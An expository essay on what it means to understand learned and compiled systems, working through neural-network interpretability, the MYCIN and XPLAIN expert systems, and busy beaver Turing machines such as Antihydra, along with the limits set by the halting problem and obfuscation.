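# Interpretability of learned systems, and whether explicitly compiled computation counts as understanding

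## What it means to interpret a learned system, and what would count as understanding it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning system gets from its inputs to its outputs. It is needed because engineers don't write the procedure that such a system follows. To make a system that tells cats from dogs in photographs, for example, a training program adjusts millions of numbers until the answers come out right, and the resulting procedure lies somewhere in those numbers. With most ordinary software, a person writes the rules first. People can also translate a written program into the numbers of a neural network without any training. Systems built from written rules seem as if they should be easy to understand, but how easy they are depends a good deal on what "understanding" means, and computer scientists and philosophers have not agreed on that.

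### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a large formula made of many small units. Each unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. In the oldest design, the unit outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The units' outputs, called *activations*, change with the network's input, while the weights, which include the thresholds, stay the same and determine what the network computes.

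A *learned network* is one whose weights are set by training. A program starts with arbitrary weights, runs examples through the network, measures the gap between the output and the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this many times.

Most current language models are transformers, a design with three main parts. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is a running sum, the *residual stream*: each layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back in. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a score for every position up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and adds in a mixture of what those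 positions hold, in those proportions. The *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that works on one position at a time and moves nothing between them. With x for the vector at one position, a layer does two things in turn:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

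### One logic gate, written and trained

Compiling a program means translating it from a language people write into a form a machine runs. The target is usually machine code, but it can also be a set of weights, and a network whose weights come from a program or an explicit design is a *compiled network*. The smallest useful example is a single unit that acts as an AND gate, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Each input has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the total passes the threshold only when both inputs are 1 and add up to 2.

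Training can also produce an AND gate. A unit starts with both weights and its threshold at zero, and repeatedly receives the four possible inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. When it outputs 0 but should output 1, the training rule adds the inputs to the weights and lowers the threshold by 1. When it outputs 1 but should output 0, the rule subtracts the inputs from the weights and raises the threshold by 1. After ten corrections, the unit has weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2, and makes no more mistakes.

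| Inputs | Total in the written unit (threshold 1.5) | Total in the trained unit (threshold 2) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The two units agree on every row. Yet someone who examined the trained unit without knowing how it was trained might conclude that its first input matters twice as much as its second, and look for a reason. Nothing about AND explains the difference, which comes from the order of the training examples. If 10 had come before 01, the weights would have been 1 and 2.

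Large learned networks are also harder to interpret because a single unit may not represent any one thing. In a *distributed representation*, many units jointly carry a piece of information, and each unit also carries other information. Many researchers also suspect *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

### Kinds of transparency

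The word "interpretable" had no agreed meaning when Lipton (2016) tried to sort out its uses in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and it hardly has one now. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which concerns anything else useful that one can learn from the model. Transparency in general means access to a system's parts and rules in a form that a person can read. Lipton describes three versions of it.

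A model is *simulatable* if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch in a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning procedure. For a linear model, which weights its inputs and adds them up, one can prove that training settles on a single solution, but nobody had such a proof for modern deep networks.

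Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common view that linear models and rules are interpretable and neural networks are not. What counts as a reasonable time to work through a model is vague, but limits on human patience and memory keep it within a few orders of magnitude, and any type of model can grow too large for them. A sufficiently long rule list or deep decision tree can therefore be harder to follow than a compact network. Decomposability can mislead as well. The weight that ties vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so its meaning depends on the whole set of inputs.

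After-the-fact explanations include written justifications, lists of similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. These explanations can be informative, and Lipton noted that people are interpretable only in this sense, since we don't inspect their neurons to understand their decisions. But moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, and a system trained to give explanations that people like may give plausible ones that have little to do with how the model works.

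*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), by the philosopher Creel, objects that being able to step through a calculation is too weak a standard for transparency. Nobody would call a huge program transparent if the only path a person could trace through it ended immediately in an error message. Creel instead asks what a person knows about the system, and distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm (*functional* transparency), of how the code realises that algorithm (*structural* transparency), and of what happened when the code ran on particular hardware with particular data (*run* transparency).

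Having one of these does not bring the others. Climate models accumulate local fixes with no theoretical motive, and these can change the algorithm a model carries out even though every line of code is readable. Cosmologists who computed the same function with two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had missed, although the algorithm was known. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal this.

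Creel's scheme applies directly to compiled systems. High-level programming languages are designed to hide machine code from the programmer, and a programmer who calls a ready-made integration function can get a plausible number from a different calculation than the one intended. Similarly, whoever wrote the source program for a compiled network knows the algorithm, but a stranger who receives only the weights may know neither the algorithm nor how the weights implement it.

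### The recipe and the result

The only readable code for a learned network is the program that trains it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and can then build variations. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection. Although Lillicrap and Kording had what they called a complete description, neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the network told a cat from a dog.

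Their explanation is that meaningful understanding, at least so far, has required a short description, and that some abilities may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and any short list would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising everyday objects may resemble Go because it depends on many particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Compression methods of the time could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed networks were no more readable. The authors recommended studying how both networks and brains learn.

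The contrast between code and weights is hard to dispute, but the pessimism about weights was a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording allowed that readable descriptions might turn up. Knowing the recipe helps answer questions about training, such as what would happen with other data or a different measure of error, but it is little help in predicting what this particular network will do with the next photograph. For example, the rule that trained the AND gate fits in a few sentences, but hardly anyone would arrive at 2, 1 and 2 without running it.

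Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the odd position of interpretability researchers. Unlike physicists, who start from imprecise observations and look for a formalism, they start with the whole formalism. They can repeat any experiment exactly and change any number in the system, but they still have to study it empirically, as if it were an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. Researchers have complete knowledge of the implementation level, which is the matrix multiplications. They don't know the algorithm or, at the level above it, what the computation is for and why it suits the task.

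### Having an explanation and grasping it

Philosophers had been working on a similar gap independently of research on neural networks. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) argues that understanding why something happens requires grasping a correct explanation, not just possessing one. Strevens imagines a biology student learning about "effective population", an adjusted head count that corrects for the false assumption that animals mate at random. The student memorises the formulas and when to use each, and gets the exercises right. The student believes the explanation and even knows it, because a competent teacher taught it. But the student has little idea why the model needs a number other than the real head count. Memorising the definition would not fix this, since one can recite a definition without being able to use it.

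Philosophers disagree about what grasp consists of. Some think it is a large and secure body of knowledge about the subject. Others think it is a set of abilities, and Strevens defends a narrow version in which it is the ability to recognise instances, such as knowing a dog when you see one. A feeling of insight is not enough, because bad explanations also produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with the argument that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

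The usual test of understanding is whether someone can answer what-if questions. On one account in the encyclopedia, a person who understands an event sees how it depends on other things, and so can say what would have happened if those things had been different. The benchmark for understanding proposed in *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, includes such questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts what-if questions about neural networks by what they vary. One can ask how the output changes if the prompt changes, whether a behaviour would still have occurred without some internal feature, or whether the same input would have led to a different result if the weights had encoded different knowledge. Correlations between activations and outputs are not enough to answer any of these.

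### Do researchers who open up networks explain them?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out, from weights and activations, the algorithm a trained network carries out. Its best results concern narrow behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) singles out induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and the circuit a small language model uses to pick the right name to end a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Some parts of that circuit detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

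An account of this sort can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe how it computes them, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, "add the inputs and compare the total with 1.5" predicts every output of the trained AND gate but gets its arithmetic wrong. The problem also occurs in published research. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), cites two published accounts of networks trained on the same algorithmic task that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

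Experiments narrow the options, but less than one might hope. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can often read information off a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Removing a part and seeing the behaviour change is better evidence, but it shows only that the part matters, not what it does. When researchers disable an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Neuroscientists had the same problem with zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds singing, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit, so the immediate effect came from disrupting other circuits. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation a part performs, and then to predict where an intervention should and should not have effects.

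Researchers also disagree over whether networks have parts in the required sense. In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein (2026) argues that networks resist decomposition and that the field's central examples are not mechanistic explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see less of a problem. They note that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) worry about piecemeal explanation because safety depends on knowing how the system works as a whole.

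Williams and colleagues' position seems more useful because it replaces an argument about the word "mechanism" with things one can check. But it matters which of those things an explanation provides. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a rough account may be enough to steer a model but far from enough to guarantee anything about it.

### Five tests

Five abilities cover most of what these authors want from an explanation. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict its behaviour on new inputs, change it as intended, guarantee limits on what it does, rebuild it from a description, and say why it is built the way it is. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. The AND gate is a small enough example to show all five.

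*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes success on new examples part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation. A table of results would cover the four possible inputs here, so a test needs an input outside the table, such as 0.7 and 0.7. The written unit's total is 1.4, below its threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 0. The trained unit's total is 2.1, above its threshold of 2, so it outputs 1. Anyone with the weights can predict this difference, but someone who knows only that both units are AND gates can't tell them apart.

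**Intervention** tests whether a person can choose the right edit in advance. Suppose the aim is to turn each AND gate into an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Lowering the written unit's threshold by 1, to 0.5, works. Lowering the trained unit's threshold by 1 makes it copy its first input, because the second input's weight of 1 equals the new threshold but does not exceed it. The trained unit's threshold has to go below 1, and the label "AND gate" is not enough to work that out.

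A **guarantee** requires showing that the system stays within some limit on every input in a stated range, including untried ones. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, checking all four combinations is a proof. If each input can be off by up to d, the written unit's total is at most 1 + 2d with one input on and at least 2 − 2d with both on, so its answer is right whenever d is less than 0.25. The trained unit has no such margin, because on the input 1, 0 its total is exactly at the threshold and any upward error flips the output. Checking every input is not possible for large networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable safety guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about its performance, as promising here.

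**Reconstruction** is the test of whether someone else can build a working system from a description short enough to pass on. For the written gate, "Weight each input by 1 and put the threshold halfway between one active input and two" is enough. A competent reader given only the words "AND gate" could build something that gets all four rows of the truth table right, but probably with other weights, so the test must specify whether the aim is to recover the behaviour or the particular unit. Lillicrap and Kording had something like this test in mind when they wished for an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful network directly, with no training.

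**Reason.** The written gate's threshold is 1.5 because the gate must distinguish totals of 1 and 2, and the midpoint leaves equal room for error on both sides. The trained gate's numbers have no such justification. They are the values that ten corrections happened to produce. For systems that people use, the reason may lie outside the machine. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but this was because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have taken that treatment away.

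## MYCIN: a medical program whose readable rules left out their reasons

Rules that anyone can read can still leave out their reasons, just as the written AND gate's threshold of 1.5 does not include the reason for choosing it. A well-documented example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to help physicians identify infections and choose drugs to treat them. Specialists supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules, and the program could display any of them in English. Programs of this kind became known as *expert systems*.

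### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules (van Melle, 1978, *The Structure of the MYCIN System*). Rule 36 is typical: if an organism is Gram-negative (one of two possible results of a dye test used to sort bacteria), rod-shaped and unable to grow in the presence of oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 for certainly false and 1 for certainly true. Certainty factors are loosely based on probability theory but are not probabilities.

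MYCIN used a method called backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and retrieved the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules to try. When the rules could not supply the answer, MYCIN asked the physician.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints part of a consultation in which MYCIN was trying to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood. Under Rule 3, if the sample comes from a normally sterile site and the organism responds to oxygen as members of its bacterial family do, it is probably one of those members. To use this rule, MYCIN first needed to find the family. Rule 37 suggests the family that includes E. coli if four conditions hold. MYCIN had already established three: the organism was Gram-negative, was a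 rod, and could grow with or without oxygen. The fourth was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish this, so MYCIN asked the physician, as question 15.

An answer of "no" completes Rule 37, which has a certainty factor of 0.8. MYCIN treated a set of conditions as only as certain as the least certain one. Here that was the oxygen result, which another rule had given a certainty of 0.8. The family therefore gets a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the program goes back to Rule 3.

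### Asking why and how

Instead of answering question 15, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN would explain that the answer would help determine the organism's family and display Rule 37, listing the three conditions already established separately from the one still open. If the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up to the next goal, determining the organism's identity, and displayed Rule 3. The physician could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established a condition. It cited Rule 27 for the oxygen result, and for the Gram stain it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

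During a consultation, MYCIN stored its goals in a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each goal and the cause of any failure. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It could also use this record to explain why something had not happened. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program cited the rule that could have led to that conclusion and explained that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod.

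These explanations were faithful in the strict sense, because MYCIN assembled them from the steps it had carried out. But the program could interpret WHY only as a request for the rule in use and the goal that rule served, so it could not tell a physician why the rule was right.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN's rules gave good results. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) collected prescriptions for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN, five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford and several others. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 55.5% of the faculty's. No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN, though Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample.

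Rules this good seemed ready to use for teaching, so Clancey built GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students with them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), an edited version of "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", explains why this went badly. The standard example is a rule that tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug binds into growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people don't want discoloured teeth. Clancey had first puzzled over the rule as a newcomer to the project in 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled knowing what every word meant without understanding why the rule was correct.

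MYCIN's rules also left out reasons that were not medical. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain bacteria. Its conditions are, in order, that the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order mattered because MYCIN pursued each condition as a goal in turn, even though order makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". The first three conditions take the program from the general diagnosis to the particular one, a strategy that physicians teach. The age condition prevents a pointless question about alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Only the last condition is the evidence that the rule links to the bacteria. All five have the same form, so a reader can't tell which purpose each one serves.

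MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered the rules, so some of the order was medically arbitrary. A student who watched the program ask about crowded housing before alcoholism might look for a medical reason, but there would be none, just as there was no reason for the trained AND gate's unequal weights.

Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed a rule very often couldn't justify it when asked, or did so slowly and tentatively, so poor documentation did not fully explain the missing reasons. He concluded that the rules were "compiled", meaning that experience had reduced the reasoning to a direct link from data to conclusion, because the steps between hardly ever change from one patient to the next.

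Adding the causal steps as extra rules would not have been enough either. Physicians usually can't observe how an organism entered the body and travelled through it, and often infer the route from the diagnosis. A program that had to establish each step before going on would diagnose badly. Clancey therefore wanted the causal account stored alongside the rules, partly duplicating them, with the strategy written out separately. A successor program, NEOMYCIN, used this separation. Untangling the old rules for it took many hours with the people who had written them.

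### Keeping the reasons while the program is written

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reached a similar conclusion, starting from a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The program could translate its code into English. When a physician typed "why?" in response to a question about blood calcium, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. The reply was accurate but did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. The programmer had needed to know that to write the check, but the program could run the check without it, so it was never included in the code.

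To fix this, Swartout had a second program write the adviser and record how it did so. The second program used two stores of knowledge. One held causal facts, such as that digitalis, low potassium and high calcium each make it more likely that a part of the heart other than its normal pacemaker will set the beat, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The other held general methods. One method was, roughly, to check for any finding that causes a dangerous change the drug also causes, and to reduce the dose if that finding is present.

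The program writer searched the causal facts for everything that fitted this method. It found low potassium and high calcium, among others, and wrote a check for each. For a patient with both, it arranged two reductions in a row, because neither condition causes the other and their effects add up. It required each reduction to be a multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

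The finished code is short. For a patient whose calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, it multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. Someone with only the code could predict the dose for any patient. But XPLAIN also had the tree of goals and choices that led to the code, so when a user asked why it needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm. For calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that included the parallel with potassium. It could also describe the general method behind all the checks, which is not in the code.

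Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old adviser reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, on the grounds that the disease made them more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the causal facts, it failed the requirement that effects add up. The medical literature showed why. Myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The disease therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. The original reasoning was legible in the code, but reading the code had not been enough to reveal the error. This is a single case, and a careful reviewer might have caught the error anyway.

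XPLAIN's explanations also had limits. Swartout rebuilt only the major portions of the adviser, and the system could not explain the requirements that had led it to combine reductions as it did. It asked the developer for any numerical constants it needed, so its record would not explain why the factor is 0.8 and not 0.7. The explanations could also be no better than the causal facts and methods, which people had written by hand.

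Swartout also considered the reverse, recovering the principles behind a finished program. This would work on programs that nobody had designed to be explained. However, the analyser would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN did, and the same code could fit more than one rationale. For example, "Reduce the dose if myxedema is present" fits both the wrong account of the disease and the right one.

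### What the rules were good for

A defender of MYCIN can reply that most users want to know what a program will do, trace how it reached its advice and correct its mistakes, and that the rules let them do all three. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's own retrospective, credits much of MYCIN's success to rules that people could add or change individually. An expert who saw a wrong conclusion could trace it to a rule and supply a better one, and the editing software could check that the new rule applied to the case at hand. Clancey also granted that the uniform format had let the team build and test the program quickly. He could find the hidden strategy only because he could read the rules and see that 40 of them might begin with the same three conditions.

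The reply is right about tracing and correction, but there is little evidence about what users want most. The MYCIN team planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the digitalis adviser and noted their questions. Some asked how it calculated a figure, but others asked why it recommended something, such as temporarily lowering the dose for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The trial was informal, but it suggests that users want justifications as well as traces.

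MYCIN passes the test of **prediction** because anyone who has the rules, the procedure for applying them and the physician's answers can work out what the program will conclude. A person can't comfortably step through all five hundred rules, a problem Lipton warned of with long rule lists, but a single line of reasoning uses only a few.

It also passes the **intervention** test for local changes, such as adding or removing a rule. Larger changes are riskier, because swapping two conditions can alter the course of a consultation and terms changed meaning as the rules multiplied. For example, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, so an edit meant for one sense could affect the other.

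MYCIN's rules support some **guarantees** but not others. For each possible conclusion, MYCIN kept a list of all the rules that could lead to it. A person could use such a list to prove that no rule reaches a certain conclusion without a certain piece of evidence. That proof would establish a limit on what the program does, but neither it nor the ten meningitis cases could show that the treatment is safe.

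**Reconstruction** of a program that asks the same questions and gives the same advice is possible from the rules, their numbering and the procedure for applying them, although this description is long. The work on NEOMYCIN showed that the description is not enough to rebuild the program with a better design.

MYCIN fails the test of **reason**, which also limits what people can do with its rules. Clancey imagines a child with a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline might cure. A physician who knows that the rule against it protects the child's teeth can see that the rule should be broken here. Someone who has only the rule can delete it and predict exactly how MYCIN's advice will change, but cannot tell whether the new advice is better.

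## Small Turing machines: complete rules, unknown behaviour

People could use MYCIN's rules to work out what the program would conclude, even though the reasons for the rules weren't included. That isn't possible with some much smaller sets of rules. The clearest examples are Turing machines, imaginary computers whose complete rules can fit on an index card. For some of these machines, nobody knows whether they will ever stop.

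### A machine with two states

The mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described these machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* and compared them to a person doing a calculation. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a small number of *states*. Here each square holds 0 or 1. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the head pick out one entry in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The entry 1RB, for example, means "write 1, move right, go to state B". This table has two states:

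| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LB |
| B | 1LA | 1R, then halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It uses four squares before it halts. If we number them 1 to 4 from the left, the head starts on square 3.

| Step | State | Square | Symbol read | Entry | Squares 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 1RB | 0 0 1 0 |
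| 2 | B | 4 | 0 | 1LA | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 1 | 1LB | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 0 | 1LA | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1RB | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 1 | 1R, halt | 1 1 1 1 |

A two-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts takes at most six steps. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for this maximum for each number of states, a puzzle known as the *busy beaver* game. The maximums for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

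### The five-state busy beaver

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The dash marks the entry at which it stops.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | – | 0LA |

Hardly anyone could guess the length of the run from these ten entries. But in 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel proved that the machine carries out a short arithmetic procedure. *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, by the science writer Brubaker, describes it. The procedure starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, the first to leave a remainder of 2. That takes fifteen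 divisions, while a random starting value would typically take about three, so the machine runs for so long partly because it happens to start from 0.

Showing that no other five-state machine halts later was much harder. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration did it. There are almost 17 trillion possible tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in entries the machine never reaches. The proof therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and branches into the different ways of filling it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

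A computer can show that a machine halts by running it to the end. For machines that never halt, the collaborators wrote *deciders*, programs that each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour. Most deciders look for a set of situations (a state, a head position and the contents of the tape) that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt. The set can be far larger than the set of situations the machine actually reaches, so a decider can prove that a machine runs forever without anyone working out what the machine is doing.

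Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, and each cycle of that loop takes more than 8 billion steps. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* compares another to a message under four unrelated layers of encryption.

In May 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, completed the proof in Coq, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Coq itself generates the machines and runs the deciders. Someone who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file, which contains the main statement and its definitions. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state result. Thanks to the proof, anyone can find out whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870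 steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will.

### Antihydra

No such limit is known yet for six states. One obstacle is Antihydra, a six-state machine that members of the collaboration picked out in June 2024 from those they could not settle. It too carries out simple arithmetic. It starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135.

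An equivalent way to keep count is to start a balance at 0, add 2 for each even number and subtract 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the balance reaches −1. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, after which the balance was above 137 billion.

Suppose each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others. Let r be the chance that the balance ever drops 1 below its present level. Half the time the next number is odd and the balance drops by 1 immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop by 3, so r = ½ + ½r³, which gives r ≈ 0.618. The chance of ever reaching −1 from a balance of n is then rⁿ⁺¹. For Antihydra, this would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

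This is strong evidence that Antihydra never halts, but it is not a proof, because each value of x is determined by the last rather than chosen at random. Blanchard and colleagues note that a poor probabilistic model can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably runs forever. Antihydra also resembles the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. As far as researchers know, solving one problem would not automatically solve the other, but the same techniques might help with both.

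AI systems have helped with many of the more recent six-state cases, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed Antihydra as undecided in early November 2026. mxdys's list of unsettled machines had 1,303 entries on 30 October.

Antihydra does well on some of the five tests of understanding. Its table is enough to rebuild it exactly and to predict any step that a computer has time to reach. Only one entry makes the machine halt, so replacing that entry with any ordinary instruction guarantees that it runs forever. But nobody has proved whether the unedited machine halts. There is also no design reason behind the table, because it was found by a systematic search.

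### What the general theorems rule out

Antihydra is one unsolved case of the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No single method can solve it for all programs. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p would halt when given its own text. D then loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p wouldn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

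In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally that if a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no method can always decide whether a program has it. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it ever prints the number 7. Such a method would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, one could silence its normal output, make it print 7 on finishing, and use the method to check whether the new program ever prints 7. Rice's theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

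Neither theorem rules out understanding a particular program, or building a tool that handles most programs and returns no answer for the rest. A complete method can also exist for a restricted class of programs, as the five-state result shows. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so if it has finitely many possible inputs, one could in principle check them all, as with the AND gate.

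It can still be very hard to determine whether a single machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

A given set of axioms can't always determine whether a machine halts. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a report that someone used ChatGPT that November to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a version of set theory, contains a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that New Foundations, if consistent, cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But the mathematicians Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have proved New Foundations consistent by working outside it, so mathematicians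 know that the machine never halts.

### Code that hides how it works

Cryptographers deliberately try to make code hard to learn from, whereas nobody designed Antihydra to be hard to analyse. For example, a program that checks a password usually stores a scrambled version of it, scrambles whatever the user types in the same way, and compares the two. A reader can follow every line and predict the response to any particular attempt, but if the password is a good one, they have no practical way to find the attempt that works.

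An *obfuscator* would extend this protection to whole programs. It would rewrite a program to compute the same thing at a reasonable speed while revealing as little as possible about how. In 2001 the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues studied an ideal version, in which having the code is no more useful than being able to run the program on chosen inputs. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs built to reveal a secret when given working code for themselves as input. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed it back in, but someone who can only run the program has no practical way to find the secret.

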